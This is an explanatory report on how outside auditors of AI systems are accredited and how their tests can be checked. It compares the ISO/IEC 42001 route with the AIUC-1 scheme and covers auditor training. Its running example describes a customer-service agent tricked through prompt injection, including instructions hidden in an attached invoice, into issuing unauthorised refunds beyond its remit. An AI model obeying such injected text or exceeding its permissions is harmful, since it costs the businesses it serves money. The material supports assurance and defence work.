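# Accrediting outside auditors of AI systems and checking that their tests were done properly

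## Accreditation, certification and testing: who does what

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against criteria set in advance. Companies that sell AI products mostly buy audits to show the result to someone else, such as a customer, insurer or regulator. If the result is good, the seller often gets a certificate too. Financial reporting and information security have worked this way for decades, and many firms from those fields now audit AI using the same vocabulary. But AI auditing is still young. ANAB, an American body that vets certifiers, approved its first certifier of AI management in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting and audit firm that won the same approval in May 2025.

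Suppose an online shop is thinking of buying an AI agent for customer service from a software company. The agent is a program built on a language model that answers customers' messages, looks up their orders and can pay out refunds on its own. The shop's security staff worry about the risks listed in *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from Fin, which sells such agents. The agent might leak one customer's data to another, make an unauthorised change, obey a message written to override its instructions (a prompt injection), or fail to pass a hard case to a human. The seller says it has dealt with these risks, but the shop cannot see the code and employs nobody who knows how to attack an agent. It asks for proof, and the seller sends a certificate and an audit firm's report. The shop's judgement of the agent now depends on whether the audit firm is any good, although the shop has never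 met the firm and neither chose nor paid it.

The same gap exists for large AI developers. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord that calls on them to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. As Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out, the accord does not define who qualifies for the work or what independence requires, so two developers could both meet its terms with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that would probably gain from stricter entry rules, which is a reason to be more sceptical of the proposed remedy than of the point about missing definitions.

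### Four activities

People in this field use "audit", "test", "certification" and "accreditation" loosely, and sellers sometimes benefit from the confusion. The words name different jobs.

In an audit, an audit firm collects evidence (documents, interviews, code, logs) and compares it with a list of requirements. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts an assessor as a third party if they are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include a colleague from another department. Certification requires more independence, and the audit firm is a separate company. The paper also distinguishes an audit, which covers outcomes, from assurance, which also covers the processes behind them. Companies do not always separate the two. Sensiba, for example, performs its audits of AI agents within what it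 calls an AI assurance practice.

In a technical test, a tester gives the running system inputs, often hostile ones, and a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) decides whether each response counts as a failure. The failure rate is the share of attempts that end in failure. The tester may be the audit firm, a specialist laboratory or the organisation that wrote the standard. An audit firm can complete an audit without a technical test.

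The Swiss government's page for small businesses, *Accreditation and certification* (kmu.admin.ch), defines certification as a third party's written confirmation that a product, process, system or person meets stated requirements. It covers only those requirements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that certifies AI agents, acknowledged these limits when it answered a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. Its *Response to Consultation* states that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that a certificate held by a provider does not show that a buyer has configured the product properly.

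Accreditation directly assesses the auditor rather than the AI system. The international definition, which ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* quotes from the standard ISO/IEC 17000, refers to "formal demonstration of its competence, impartiality and consistent operation", where "its" means the auditor's. Accreditation covers only specific kinds of work, so a firm accredited to certify information security has not yet demonstrated that it can assess AI systems.

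### Two chains of trust

The shop cannot vet the audit firm, so it relies on someone who has. The two widely used arrangements differ in who does the vetting.

In the older arrangement, an accreditation body assesses a certification body, which audits clients and issues their certificates. For AI, the main standard here is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. A companion document, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, sets out what a certification body needs in order to audit against that standard. Accreditation bodies such as ANAB use the same document to assess certification bodies. ANAB does not sell certificates to the certification bodies' clients.

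The other arrangement has no accreditation body. A scheme owner writes the standard and decides which firms may audit against it, and the client picks one of those firms. AIUC does this with AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. According to AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board, accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the assessment. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes the same sequence from the auditor's side: agree which agent is in scope, collect and review evidence, put the agent through adversarial testing, and compile everything into a report for AIUC.

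| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Approves the audit firm | An accreditation body such as ANAB | AIUC |
| Examines the client's evidence | Certification body | Accredited audit firm |
| Tests the agent's behaviour | Nobody; the standard concerns management | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | Certification body | AIUC |

AIUC fills four of the five cells in the right-hand column. The security executive Lenny Zeltser concludes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority, with no external accreditation body behind it. AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies, which raises questions about conflicts of interest as well as competence. The arrangement does have advantages. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, and because it approves its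 own auditors, it can presumably pass changes on to them faster than an accreditation body could. Its scheme also includes testing the agent, which the ISO chain does not.

The same firms often work in both chains. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers audits of operational controls for AIUC-1 and also lists accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies. Schellman was the first firm in the United States to join each chain. ANAB accredited Sensiba for ISO/IEC 42001 well before AIUC accredited it provisionally, pending a witness audit (a real audit that an assessor observes). Full AIUC-1 accreditation followed in November 2026 (Sensiba, 2026). "Accredited" can therefore mean two things in one firm's brochure, so the shop should ask who accredited the firm and for what.

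In both chains, the accrediting organisation assesses a firm in general from a sample of its work. This is a limitation because the shop relies on one job, done by particular people in a particular month, and the organisation may never review that job.

### Procedures, safeguards and behaviour

The scope of an audit matters as much as who performed it. Kim and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, distinguish process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine the AI system's properties and capabilities. For agents, it is useful to divide technology-oriented audits further, because showing that a safeguard exists takes different evidence from showing that the agent behaves well. Refunds illustrate the difference, and AIUC-1 has both kinds of requirement.

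Procedures are what the organisation has written down and can show it follows. Under requirement E004, the seller must document which changes to the system need formal approval, name a person accountable for each, and keep records of the approvals. An auditor checks this by reading the policy and looking at some of the records, for example to see whether anyone approved raising the refund limit from $50 to $500.

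Safeguards are mechanisms in the product. Requirement D003 covers restrictions on the agent's tools, which are the connections it uses to act on other systems. The auditor checks the configuration for a list of permitted tools and a cap on transactions, and the logs for a record of each tool call. Sensiba describes this work as a review of production code, configuration and logs. It takes more skill than reading a policy, but the safeguard doesn't change while the auditor examines it.

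Behaviour is what the agent does when someone tries to make it misbehave. Requirement D004 calls for outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. In AIUC's refund example, the tester attempts unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's remit. An agent can fail these tests even when its paperwork and safeguards are in order. For example, a customer might talk the agent into six refunds of $400 each. The shop would lose $2,400 even though the $500 cap worked as configured and the approval records were complete.

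Conversely, an agent may behave well in every test this quarter because the underlying model is cautious, while the seller has no cap and no process for noticing when a new model is less cautious. This is why sellers increasingly combine certificates. Desai mentions a joint offering by AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a service company's general controls.

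Buyers cannot reliably tell from a requirement's title what kind of evidence it calls for. Under AIUC-1's requirement on catastrophic misuse, for instance, the seller must "implement or document guardrails". Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the standard's safety and society parts, where documentation alone can satisfy a requirement.

### Why behaviour is hardest to check from a report

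A sceptical reader of an audit report can ask to see the approval policy or the configuration file and will find roughly what the auditor found. The reader can't check a system's behaviour during a test in the same way, because afterwards there is only somebody's account of it.

An agent's outputs vary because a language model normally picks each piece of its answer partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. An agent may refuse an improper refund nine times and grant it the tenth, even if the request is identical each time. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports from its members' practice that results also shift with small changes in wording and with settings such as temperature, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) treats some of this variability as unavoidable. So a shop that repeats one attack from an auditor's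 report and gets a different answer has learned very little about the auditor.

AIUC lists changes that should trigger a reassessment of a product, including a new model version, an edited system prompt (the standing instructions that the seller gives the model), new tools, wider permissions and altered memory. The list also covers events outside the product, such as a new kind of attack. The company that supplies the underlying model controls some of these changes, and the seller may have little influence over them. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months, with tests every quarter, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. A retest in March provides little evidence about an agent if its maker swaps the model in April, and the next scheduled test may not come until June.

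The most serious problem is that a weak test of an unsafe system can produce the same failure rate as a rigorous test of a safe one. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts and the grader marks three as failures, a rate of 0.3%. The agent could be robust and the attackers skilled. The agent could also be fragile, but tested with prompts copied from an old public list that its input filter already recognises. Or it could have failed 30 times, with a grader that caught only one failure in ten. The failure rate alone can't distinguish these cases, and making more attempts doesn't help. Limebear, who writes for the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. That averages about 417 per category, but a buyer would still need to know how hard the attacks were and how the grader scored them.

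An expert reading a test plan can see if it omits a whole class of attack. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewing methods cannot catch implementation errors that emerge only when somebody runs the test. It says that repeating a test often reveals such errors, along with biases in the scoring. It adds that few organisations can rigorously assess the most advanced models, and that their results are hard to compare because of a lack of technical standards.

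### Incompetence, low effort and dishonesty

Suppose the report on the refund agent records strong resistance to manipulation, but the agent in fact gives money away to anyone who asks in the right way. The report could be wrong for three different reasons, which look identical to the shop.

The tester may not have known how to do the job. For example, the team may have typed hostile messages into the chat window but never thought to hide instructions in an attached invoice, which the agent also reads. Desai notes that this market now brings together technical evaluators, who understand attacks and model behaviour, and assurance professionals, who understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies anyone to assess everything. Training, examinations and supervised practice are meant to address this lack of competence, as are proficiency tests, in which testers examine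 an item whose faults the organiser already knows.

A tester who knows how to do the work properly may still cut corners, for example by reusing last year's prompts, sampling two log files when twenty were required, or accepting the seller's explanation of an odd result to meet a deadline. Zeltser sees pressure to do this in the older SOC 2 market, where audit firms compete for repeat business and promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of the reports. An examination will not catch the problem, because such a tester can pass it. A witness audit may not either, because people work carefully while an assessor is in the room. Somebody has to review the records of ordinary jobs or repeat part of the work without warning.

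Test results can also be wrong because someone lied. The tester might delete failures, invent runs, or soften a finding after the client complained. A firm that knowingly prices an audit too low to do it properly is somewhere between laziness and fraud, and an investigator might struggle to say which. Records are less useful for detecting lies than for detecting low effort, because a dishonest firm can write its records to match its conclusions. Repeating the test independently is a better check, as are logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The client may also lie. A seller can hand over a specially hardened copy of the agent for the test and ship a different one to the shop. Even a well-trained, honest tester would then report accurately on the wrong agent, and only evidence of which software was running in each place would expose the switch.

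## How an audit firm gets accredited

To be accredited in the ISO system, an audit firm applies to an accreditation body. Assessors read the firm's procedures, visit its office and watch it audit a real client (a "witness audit"), and then someone other than the assessors decides whether to accredit it. The process takes months; Schellman, the first firm that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, took eight, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. AIUC also uses witness audits when it admits firms to AIUC-1, but it has published far less about what it looks for.

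### The rules for assessors and audit firms

Under ISO/IEC 17011, accreditation bodies may not sell the kinds of service they assess, and the people who decide on an application must not have taken part in the assessment. The bodies must also reassess each firm at least every five years, normally with no more than two years between visits.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to any firm that certifies management systems, such as those for quality, the environment or information security. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for firms that certify AI management systems. India's accreditation body, NABCB, checks applicants against both standards with a single form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which reproduces the clauses one by one, including many about impartiality.

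The general standard bars certification bodies from doing any management-system consulting. For clients seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that this includes consulting on their systems for managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The certification body can't carry out a client's internal audit either, even if it calls the work an inspection. Auditors may point out a weakness they find, as long as they don't recommend a particular remedy. For example, an auditor could tell the maker of the refund agent that nobody reviews changes to the refund limit. An auditor who also designed the review process would be checking their own work in the next year's audit.

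Under the general standard, a certification body can outsource some work to another organisation if it meets certain conditions, but ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits this for certification against ISO/IEC 42001. The body may still hire individual auditors on contract. Without this ban, a buyer could rely on an accredited firm's name even though the audit was done by a company that no accreditation body had assessed.

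A firm must also define the knowledge each technical area requires. An area can be a field of AI such as language processing, an application such as fraud detection, or a combination of the two. No single auditor has to know everything, but the team as a whole must be competent to audit the client's systems. A firm with a good record of auditing image recognition in factories may therefore need different people to audit an AI agent that handles refunds.

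ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, after ANAB had already accredited Schellman (September 2024) and Sensiba (May 2025). ANAB must therefore have assessed both firms against other criteria, perhaps including a draft of the new standard. BSI (2025) announced that in November 2025 it became the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by UKAS, the British accreditation body. A buyer considering a firm accredited before July 2025 could reasonably ask whether the accreditation body has since reassessed it against ISO/IEC 42006.

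### From application to decision

The firm first applies for accreditation to a named standard. ANAB publishes a list of applicants, with each firm's location, the standard and the date, and invites comments. It answers every comment it receives within 30 days of the application. A former client or employee can therefore raise a problem before the firm is accredited, but only if someone reads the list.

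In the document review, the applicant shows where its procedures meet each clause. On NABCB's form, the firm lists the relevant document and passage in one column, and the assessors mark compliance and add comments. The form has room for two rounds of replies. One clause, for example, requires a competent evaluator to observe each new auditor conducting an audit before the firm relies on that person, so the applicant has to cite the procedure that arranges this. At this stage the assessors can confirm that the procedure exists, but they learn little about whether the firm follows it.

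Assessors find out more at the firm's office, where they can compare its procedures with its files. An assessor might pick a certificate that the firm has issued and work backwards, checking who made the decision and whether that person understood the audit report. The assessor might also check whether the auditors had the knowledge required by the firm's own criteria and whether any of them had recently worked for the client. Sensiba reports that ANAB examined its certification policies, its procedures and how well it carried them out before accrediting it for ISO/IEC 42001.

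Next, in the witness audit, the assessor watches the firm's audit of a client without taking part. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the client's audit has two stages. Stage 1 covers the client's documents and the design of its management system, and stage 2 covers how well that system works in practice.

Suppose the client makes the refund agent. In stage 2, the auditor asks how the company chose its $500 limit, reads the risk assessment and traces several changes to the agent back to their approvals. The assessor judges the auditor's work, including whether the auditor or the client chose which changes to trace, and whether the auditor noticed that one approval was missing. Later, the assessor can compare the written report with what happened in the room.

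ISO/IEC 42006 requires an audit firm acting as a certification body to ask the client before the audit whether it will withhold anything as confidential, including source code and raw data. If the firm cannot do a proper audit without that material, it must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead until they agree on access. A firm keen to win its first AI client may find this rule hard to follow, so an assessor has good reason to check that it does.

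An applicant has to find a client willing to take part in a witness audit before it can advertise accreditation. Once the firm has corrected any shortcomings, people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it. Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, reported that the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four certification bodies worldwide for ISO/IEC 42001 by September 2026. Its assessors therefore have few accredited firms to compare a new applicant with.

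### Surveillance and suspension

After accrediting a firm, the accreditation body keeps sampling its work through further office visits and witness audits. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the firm must also monitor each of its auditors by watching them work on site, reading their reports and gathering the views of clients or the wider market. The accreditation body checks whether this monitoring works, because its assessors can attend only a small share of the audits.

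If a firm fails to correct serious problems, the accreditation body can suspend, narrow or withdraw its accreditation. During a suspension, the firm cannot issue new accredited certificates for the affected work. The seller probably would not tell the online shop about this, and the seller's certificate would look the same as before. The shop can ask the firm to confirm the status of a certificate, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the firm to do, and can check the firm's own status with the accreditation body.

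Accreditation bodies mostly evaluate one another, under international agreements that allow a certificate backed in one country to count in others. The aerospace industry also has overseers observe an accreditation body's lead assessor at work on a client organisation. IAQG's *Accreditation Body (AB) Witness Assessment Check Sheet* (2026) is the form for these observations, and it starts with a risk assessment and the oversight activities to be completed. Aircraft makers have a reason to pay for this extra oversight because they depend heavily on their suppliers' certificates. Large buyers of AI agents may eventually decide that they also have a reason to pay for it.

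### Auditing management and testing a product

ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation shows that a firm can judge how an organisation manages AI. To earn it, a firm has to know about risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias, software development and the technologies in the client's systems. It does not have to show that it can break into an AI agent. At the witness audit, the assessor might see an auditor ask for the client's record of prompt-injection tests and what the client did about the failures. The auditor would not normally attempt an attack, so the assessor learns nothing about whether the auditor could devise one.

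Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The client may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that could suggest the product conforms. A badge inside the refund agent's chat window would probably break that rule.

Two other standards come closer to what the shop wants to know. ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The body evaluates the product against stated requirements, and someone who did not carry out the evaluation decides whether to certify it. Any testing in the evaluation has to meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories.

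A laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 must show that its methods are fit for their purpose, that its staff can carry them out and that its records would allow someone to repeat the work. It must also evaluate the uncertainty of its results and compare its performance with that of other laboratories, for example through proficiency tests. A laboratory that tests for prompt injection might check its attacks by running them on an agent with known weaknesses. If 3 of 1,000 attempts then succeeded against the agent being audited, the laboratory might report a failure rate of 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.9%. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that stronger attacks would succeed more often.

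Laboratory accreditation normally covers named tests or methods, which is a problem for AI because attacks go out of date quickly. Accreditation bodies can grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory revise its methods under procedures that the assessors have already examined, provided it shows that each revised method works. A buyer therefore has to read the scope to learn what an "accredited AI laboratory" is accredited to test. For example, a laboratory accredited to measure the accuracy of image classifiers may never have attacked an agent that can spend money.

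The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, has a section on how the country might support a high-quality market for outside AI assurance.

### AIUC-1's route

AIUC-1 certifies an agent, so it is closer in purpose to product certification than to ISO/IEC 42001. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

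Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says certifying an agent usually takes four to eight weeks. After scoping, AIUC's team assesses the gaps between the client's practice and the standard, then helps the client close them, including by updating policies and making technical changes. AIUC then tests the agent, and finally the audit firm evaluates the evidence. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results as well as the certificate, which reflects only the annual audit.

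ANAB accredited Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001, and AIUC accredited it for AIUC-1. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* mistakenly combines the two by calling Schellman the first "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor", probably because the firm's chief executive mentions both accreditations in one sentence of its announcement (Schellman, 2026). The announcement also confirms the division of work that AIUC described to the Financial Stability Board, in which AIUC both does the testing and issues the certificate.

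AIUC may have begun to let outside laboratories run the tests, but nothing in its auditors' descriptions suggests this. BSI offers only the audit of operational controls. Sensiba describes a testing stage in its own service without saying who runs it, so a hurried buyer could assume that Sensiba does. AIUC's own tests could satisfy a requirement for outside experts because AIUC is external to the client, although it also owns the scheme.

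AIUC-1 accreditation concerns the review of evidence, so it does little to show that a firm can attack an agent. The firm may well have that skill: Schellman sells AI red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and Coalfire sells AI security testing. AIUC's own competence as a tester is a separate matter.

AIUC also differs from the ISO route in that it helps clients close gaps. A certification body that updated a client's policies and then certified the result would break the consulting rules in ISO/IEC 42006. Those rules don't bind AIUC, which can point out that an outside firm makes the audit findings. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and not as a consultant, although its earlier announcement listed "certification guidance" among its services under the partnership. That might only mean explaining the process. The ISO rules specify in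 writing what counts as consulting, and even cover what an auditor may say in a training course.

### Sensiba's admission and the other firms

Sensiba, for example, first received provisional accreditation from AIUC. Sensiba said this meant that a witness audit was under way and that it would receive full accreditation once it completed the audit to AIUC-1's standards. In the meantime, it advertised itself as provisionally accredited to perform AIUC-1 audits. On 4 November 2026, Sensiba announced that it was now a fully accredited assessor.

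Provisional status is sensible because a firm needs a client before anyone can watch it work. Buyers who know what the label means can tell that the assessment isn't finished. But the firm can also use AIUC's name to market AIUC-1 audits before it has passed. If the shop's seller used a firm with provisional status, the shop should ask whether AIUC reviewed that audit more closely than usual and whether the firm later won full accreditation.

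Sensiba's explanation leaves out a good deal. It does not identify the observer, give the number of audits under observation, or describe what would have made the firm fail. AIUC does not appear to have published these details either. Nor has it set out publicly:

- what experience a firm and its auditors need
- how long accreditation lasts, and how often AIUC repeats a witness audit
- the grounds on which it would suspend a firm, and what would happen to that firm's past audits
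- how a rejected firm can appeal

AIUC may have good internal rules on all of this, but outsiders, including firms deciding whether to apply, can't compare them with the clauses that NABCB's assessors check.

The public record of admitted firms is uneven because it comes mostly from the firms' own announcements. Coalfire (2026) reported provisional accreditation in May. Sensiba named BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as fellow AIUC-1 auditors but did not give their status.

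| Firm | Known position in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Schellman | Accredited, February 2026 |
| Sensiba | Fully accredited, November 2026 |
| Coalfire | Provisionally accredited, May 2026; may have advanced since |
| BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind | Auditors according to Sensiba; provisional or full status unclear |
| BSI | Offers the operational controls audit; accreditation status unclear |

### How the two routes compare

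| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the audit firm | An accreditation body such as ANAB | AIUC |
| Who assesses that assessor | Other accreditation bodies | No outside body that AIUC has disclosed |
| What the assessor observes | An audit of a client's AI management | An AIUC-1 audit; AIUC has not said which parts |
| When the firm gets its status | After the witness audit | Provisional status during it, full status after |
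| How often the assessor returns | Normally at least every two years | Unpublished |
| How often the firm returns to its client | Yearly, on a three-year certificate | Yearly, on a one-year certificate |

The biggest gap is in the second row. If ANAB became careless, accreditation bodies abroad could notice and would have reason to object, since their countries accept certificates that rest on ANAB's judgement. AIUC has well-known partners, but partnership is a weaker check. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that runs a public registry of cloud and AI providers, now lets companies in the registry display their AIUC-1 certification. But it also helped develop the standard, and a registry entry concerns the certified company rather than the auditor. In October 2026, the AICPA joined AIUC to launch what the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from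 AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA governs SOC 2, the other half of that offering, but this does not by itself make it responsible for the quality of AIUC-1 audits. Desai, whose firm performs both kinds of work, argues that assessors should face independent quality review and disclose their commercial relationships before they begin. It would be reasonable to ask the same of scheme owners.

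### Auditors who know they are being watched

Both routes depend on the witness audit, in which the auditors know that an assessor is watching. They may try harder as a result, but that won't give them skills they lack. A team that doesn't realise that the refund agent reads attached invoices, and that an attacker could hide instructions in one, will miss the problem however hard it tries. Failing a witness audit is therefore strong evidence against a firm. Passing one shows what the firm can do with its best people on a well-prepared job, but is much weaker evidence of the quality of its routine work when it is busy.

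Suppose a firm carries out 50 audits a year and rushes 15 of them. An assessor who observed one audit at random, without warning, would have a 30% chance of catching a rushed one. Three such visits would raise the chance to about two in three. If the firm had notice of the visits, the chance could fall close to zero however many there were, because the firm would take care on those days. Notice is also hard to avoid, since the client has to agree to let the assessor into confidential meetings.

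An accreditation body can choose which audit to observe, so that the firm can't pick its easiest client and strongest team. It can also read the files of audits it didn't observe, as assessors do on office visits. This catches missing work, such as an auditor checking two log files when the plan called for twenty. It is less likely to catch an auditor who opened all twenty but didn't read them properly.

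Comparing the audits an assessor observes with those the team does alone would be more revealing. If a team records four serious findings when an assessor is present but averages one at similar clients when alone, the accreditation body should ask why. The clients might differ, so a single comparison proves little, but a pattern over several years would be hard to explain that way. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also includes client feedback in the monitoring of auditors, but this is weaker evidence because a client that got its certificate after an easy audit has little reason to complain.

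Unlike an ordinary accreditation body, AIUC tests every agent itself and also receives the audit firm's report on that agent before issuing a certificate. If the firm reported that a working control stops the refund agent from paying anyone twice, but AIUC's testers had already obtained six refunds on one order, AIUC would have evidence of a careless audit. It would have this evidence without sending an observer, and from a job on which the firm had no reason to take extra care. The check works only where a control affects behaviour that the tests cover, so it would miss a badly reviewed approval policy. AIUC has not said whether it uses its test results in this way.

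## What auditors must know and how they are trained

A thorough audit of the refund agent takes six kinds of knowledge, and few people have them all:

- Audit method: choosing which records to examine, tracing a claim back to its source and recording what the evidence showed.
- The standard: knowing what each requirement demands and what would satisfy it.
- How agents are built: the $500 refund limit might sit in the payment code, which enforces it, or only in the system prompt, where a persuasive customer might talk the model out of it.
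- Adversarial testing: devising attacks, and changing them when the first ones fail.
- Statistics: if an agent fails none of 50 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.
- The client's field: someone who knows online retail will ask how the agent handles customers who falsely say that a parcel never arrived.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of each role

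ISO/IEC 42006 specifies what people must know to plan an audit, carry it out or review the report. BSI says the standard sets criteria for each role because the certification market is new. The table is based on the clauses in NABCB's form.

| Knowledge | Every auditor | The team between them | Whoever plans the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit method | Principles of auditing; management systems | Tracing serious incidents back to the relevant part of the management system | Nothing beyond the general standard |
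| The standard | ISO/IEC 42001 and related documents | All the controls in its annex | ISO/IEC 42001 and related documents |
| How AI is built | Basic concepts; the life cycle of an AI system | Algorithms, machine learning, software development | Basic concepts; the life cycle of an AI system |
| Adversarial testing | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Statistics | Not named | Not named, though data science is | Not named |
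| The client's field | Terminology, technologies, risks and usual practice | Codes of conduct and good practice for trustworthy AI | Terminology, technologies and risks |

The client's own test results are part of the evidence, but an auditor who knows nothing about attacks or margins of error can do little more than confirm that a test report exists.

People who review audit reports need to know nearly as much as the audit team, so they should be able to question a technical finding. The person who makes the final decision can know less about the technology, as long as someone else reviews the report.

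To become an auditor, a person needs university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI systems. The clause doesn't require this year's work to be technical, so writing AI policies might count. The person also needs 24 hours of training and recent experience of either ten audit days or three complete audits. The audits can cover quality or information security, so a new AI auditor may never have audited the management of AI.

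Team leaders need more experience, including supervised audits under someone who has carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until 2027, the standard accepts three information security audits in place of the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Without this exception, the first firms in the market would have struggled to find team leaders.

A firm can fill gaps in its auditors' knowledge by bringing in a technical expert, such as a specialist in attacking language models. The firm decides case by case what qualifications the expert needs. An auditor must accompany and direct the expert, who may not act as an auditor. Under the general standard, experts' hours do not count toward the required audit time, so an expert is an extra cost. ISO/IEC 42006 seems more lenient, because its own audit times include the hours of experts who work on site.

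### Courses, exams and observed audits

Most credentials test what a person knows. ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, offers one called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, according to Global Knowledge's *AAIA Exam*. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 33% of the weight to governance and risk, 46% to AI operations and 21% to auditing tools and techniques. The syllabus includes methods for testing AI, threats specific to AI, and sampling, so it covers some of what ISO/IEC 42006 leaves out. But a candidate can correctly answer a multiple-choice question about prompt injection without ever having carried out such an attack.

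Candidates for the AAIA certification must already hold an auditing or accounting qualification, and ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* requires holders to complete ten hours of AI education a year. Nobody has to watch them audit an AI system. Ten hours may be enough to keep up with changes in regulation, but it is very little for keeping up with new attacks.

Courses for ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors teach people how to run an audit. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Training Course* covers planning, conducting, reporting and following up an audit, and includes role plays. It is open to consultants as well as auditors, so attendance alone is weak evidence that a person has ever audited anyone. Trainers can also assess how people perform in class. DNV's *Quality Management System Auditor/Lead Auditor Training Course as per ISO 9001:2026*, which covers quality rather than AI, requires participants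 to pass both continuous assessment and a final exam. However, a role play is easier than a real audit, where the client may be evasive and the records incomplete.

Some organisations certify the individual separately from the course. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* offers a lead auditor certificate under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. That standard allows written, oral, practical and observed assessments, so the certificate's reference to it doesn't show whether an examiner watched the holder work. BSI's general auditor qualification combines exams with some evidence of performance. Applicants list audits they have done, and BSI asks for feedback from a line manager or client who observed or took part in one, though either may have reasons to be generous.

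The strongest evidence of performance is the observed audit that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires of each new auditor. Unlike in a witness audit, the observer works for the firm that wants to use the auditor. An observer who has never attacked an AI agent can't tell whether the new auditor asked the right questions about attacks.

### How the aerospace industry does it

In aerospace, the industry's quality group, IAQG, decides which auditors are qualified instead of leaving it to each audit firm. Since early September 2026, only auditors authenticated by IAQG may carry out certification audits under its scheme. Firms schedule audits in a shared database, which lets them assign auditors only to the standards and roles for which IAQG has approved them.

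Under IAQG's *Requirements by Application Type*, new lead auditors must pass two courses and any associated exams. They must also have led 15 days of full audits in the past two years, including at least one audit that covered design and development. They need five years' aerospace work within the past eight, with direct involvement in areas such as engineering, manufacturing or quality. Ordinary team members need three years' related work, which can come from another safety-critical industry such as nuclear power or medical devices.

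ISO/IEC 42006 requires only one year of work related to AI. If AIUC copied the aerospace rule and required five years of work on AI agents, almost nobody would qualify, because the technology is so new. AIUC could more easily copy the rule that accepts experience from related fields, which for agents might include software security and payment fraud.

IAQG's *Ongoing Authentication* sets a minimum number of audit days and professional development hours each year. IAQG also monitors auditors' performance through the audit data they submit, and firms must tell it when an attempt to improve a weak auditor fails. IAQG can then end the auditor's authentication, so a firm can't just quietly let a poor auditor move to a competitor.

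The aerospace scheme also has gaps. Its new entry criteria do not list an observed audit, although IAQG's *Initial Application Help* mentions witness audits in an older route that remains open for a limited time. Applicants who complete the transition training in 2026 can take a general quality course instead of the aerospace one. IAQG has postponed its industry knowledge exam, which covers subjects such as counterfeit parts and product safety, until the year that begins in July 2027, according to its *ASD Industry Knowledge*.

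### Train auditors or hire testers?

A firm that wants to audit AI agents can teach its existing auditors about AI or bring in people who already attack AI systems. The two groups tend to miss different things.

Conventional auditors are good at checking whether the maker of the refund agent approved every change to the refund limit, and at noticing that two months of records are missing. But they are more likely to accept a screenshot of a safeguard without asking how an attacker might get around it. They may check that a reported failure rate of 0.3% matches the test log, but not whether the attacks used in the test were any good.

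Specialist testers are more likely to try hiding an instruction in an invoice, and to keep changing it until it works. But they may spend three days on one interesting weakness and neglect the other requirements. They may not check that the agent they attacked is the version customers use. They may also report a successful attack without keeping the records others would need to confirm it, or suggest a fix to the client, which ISO auditors must not do.

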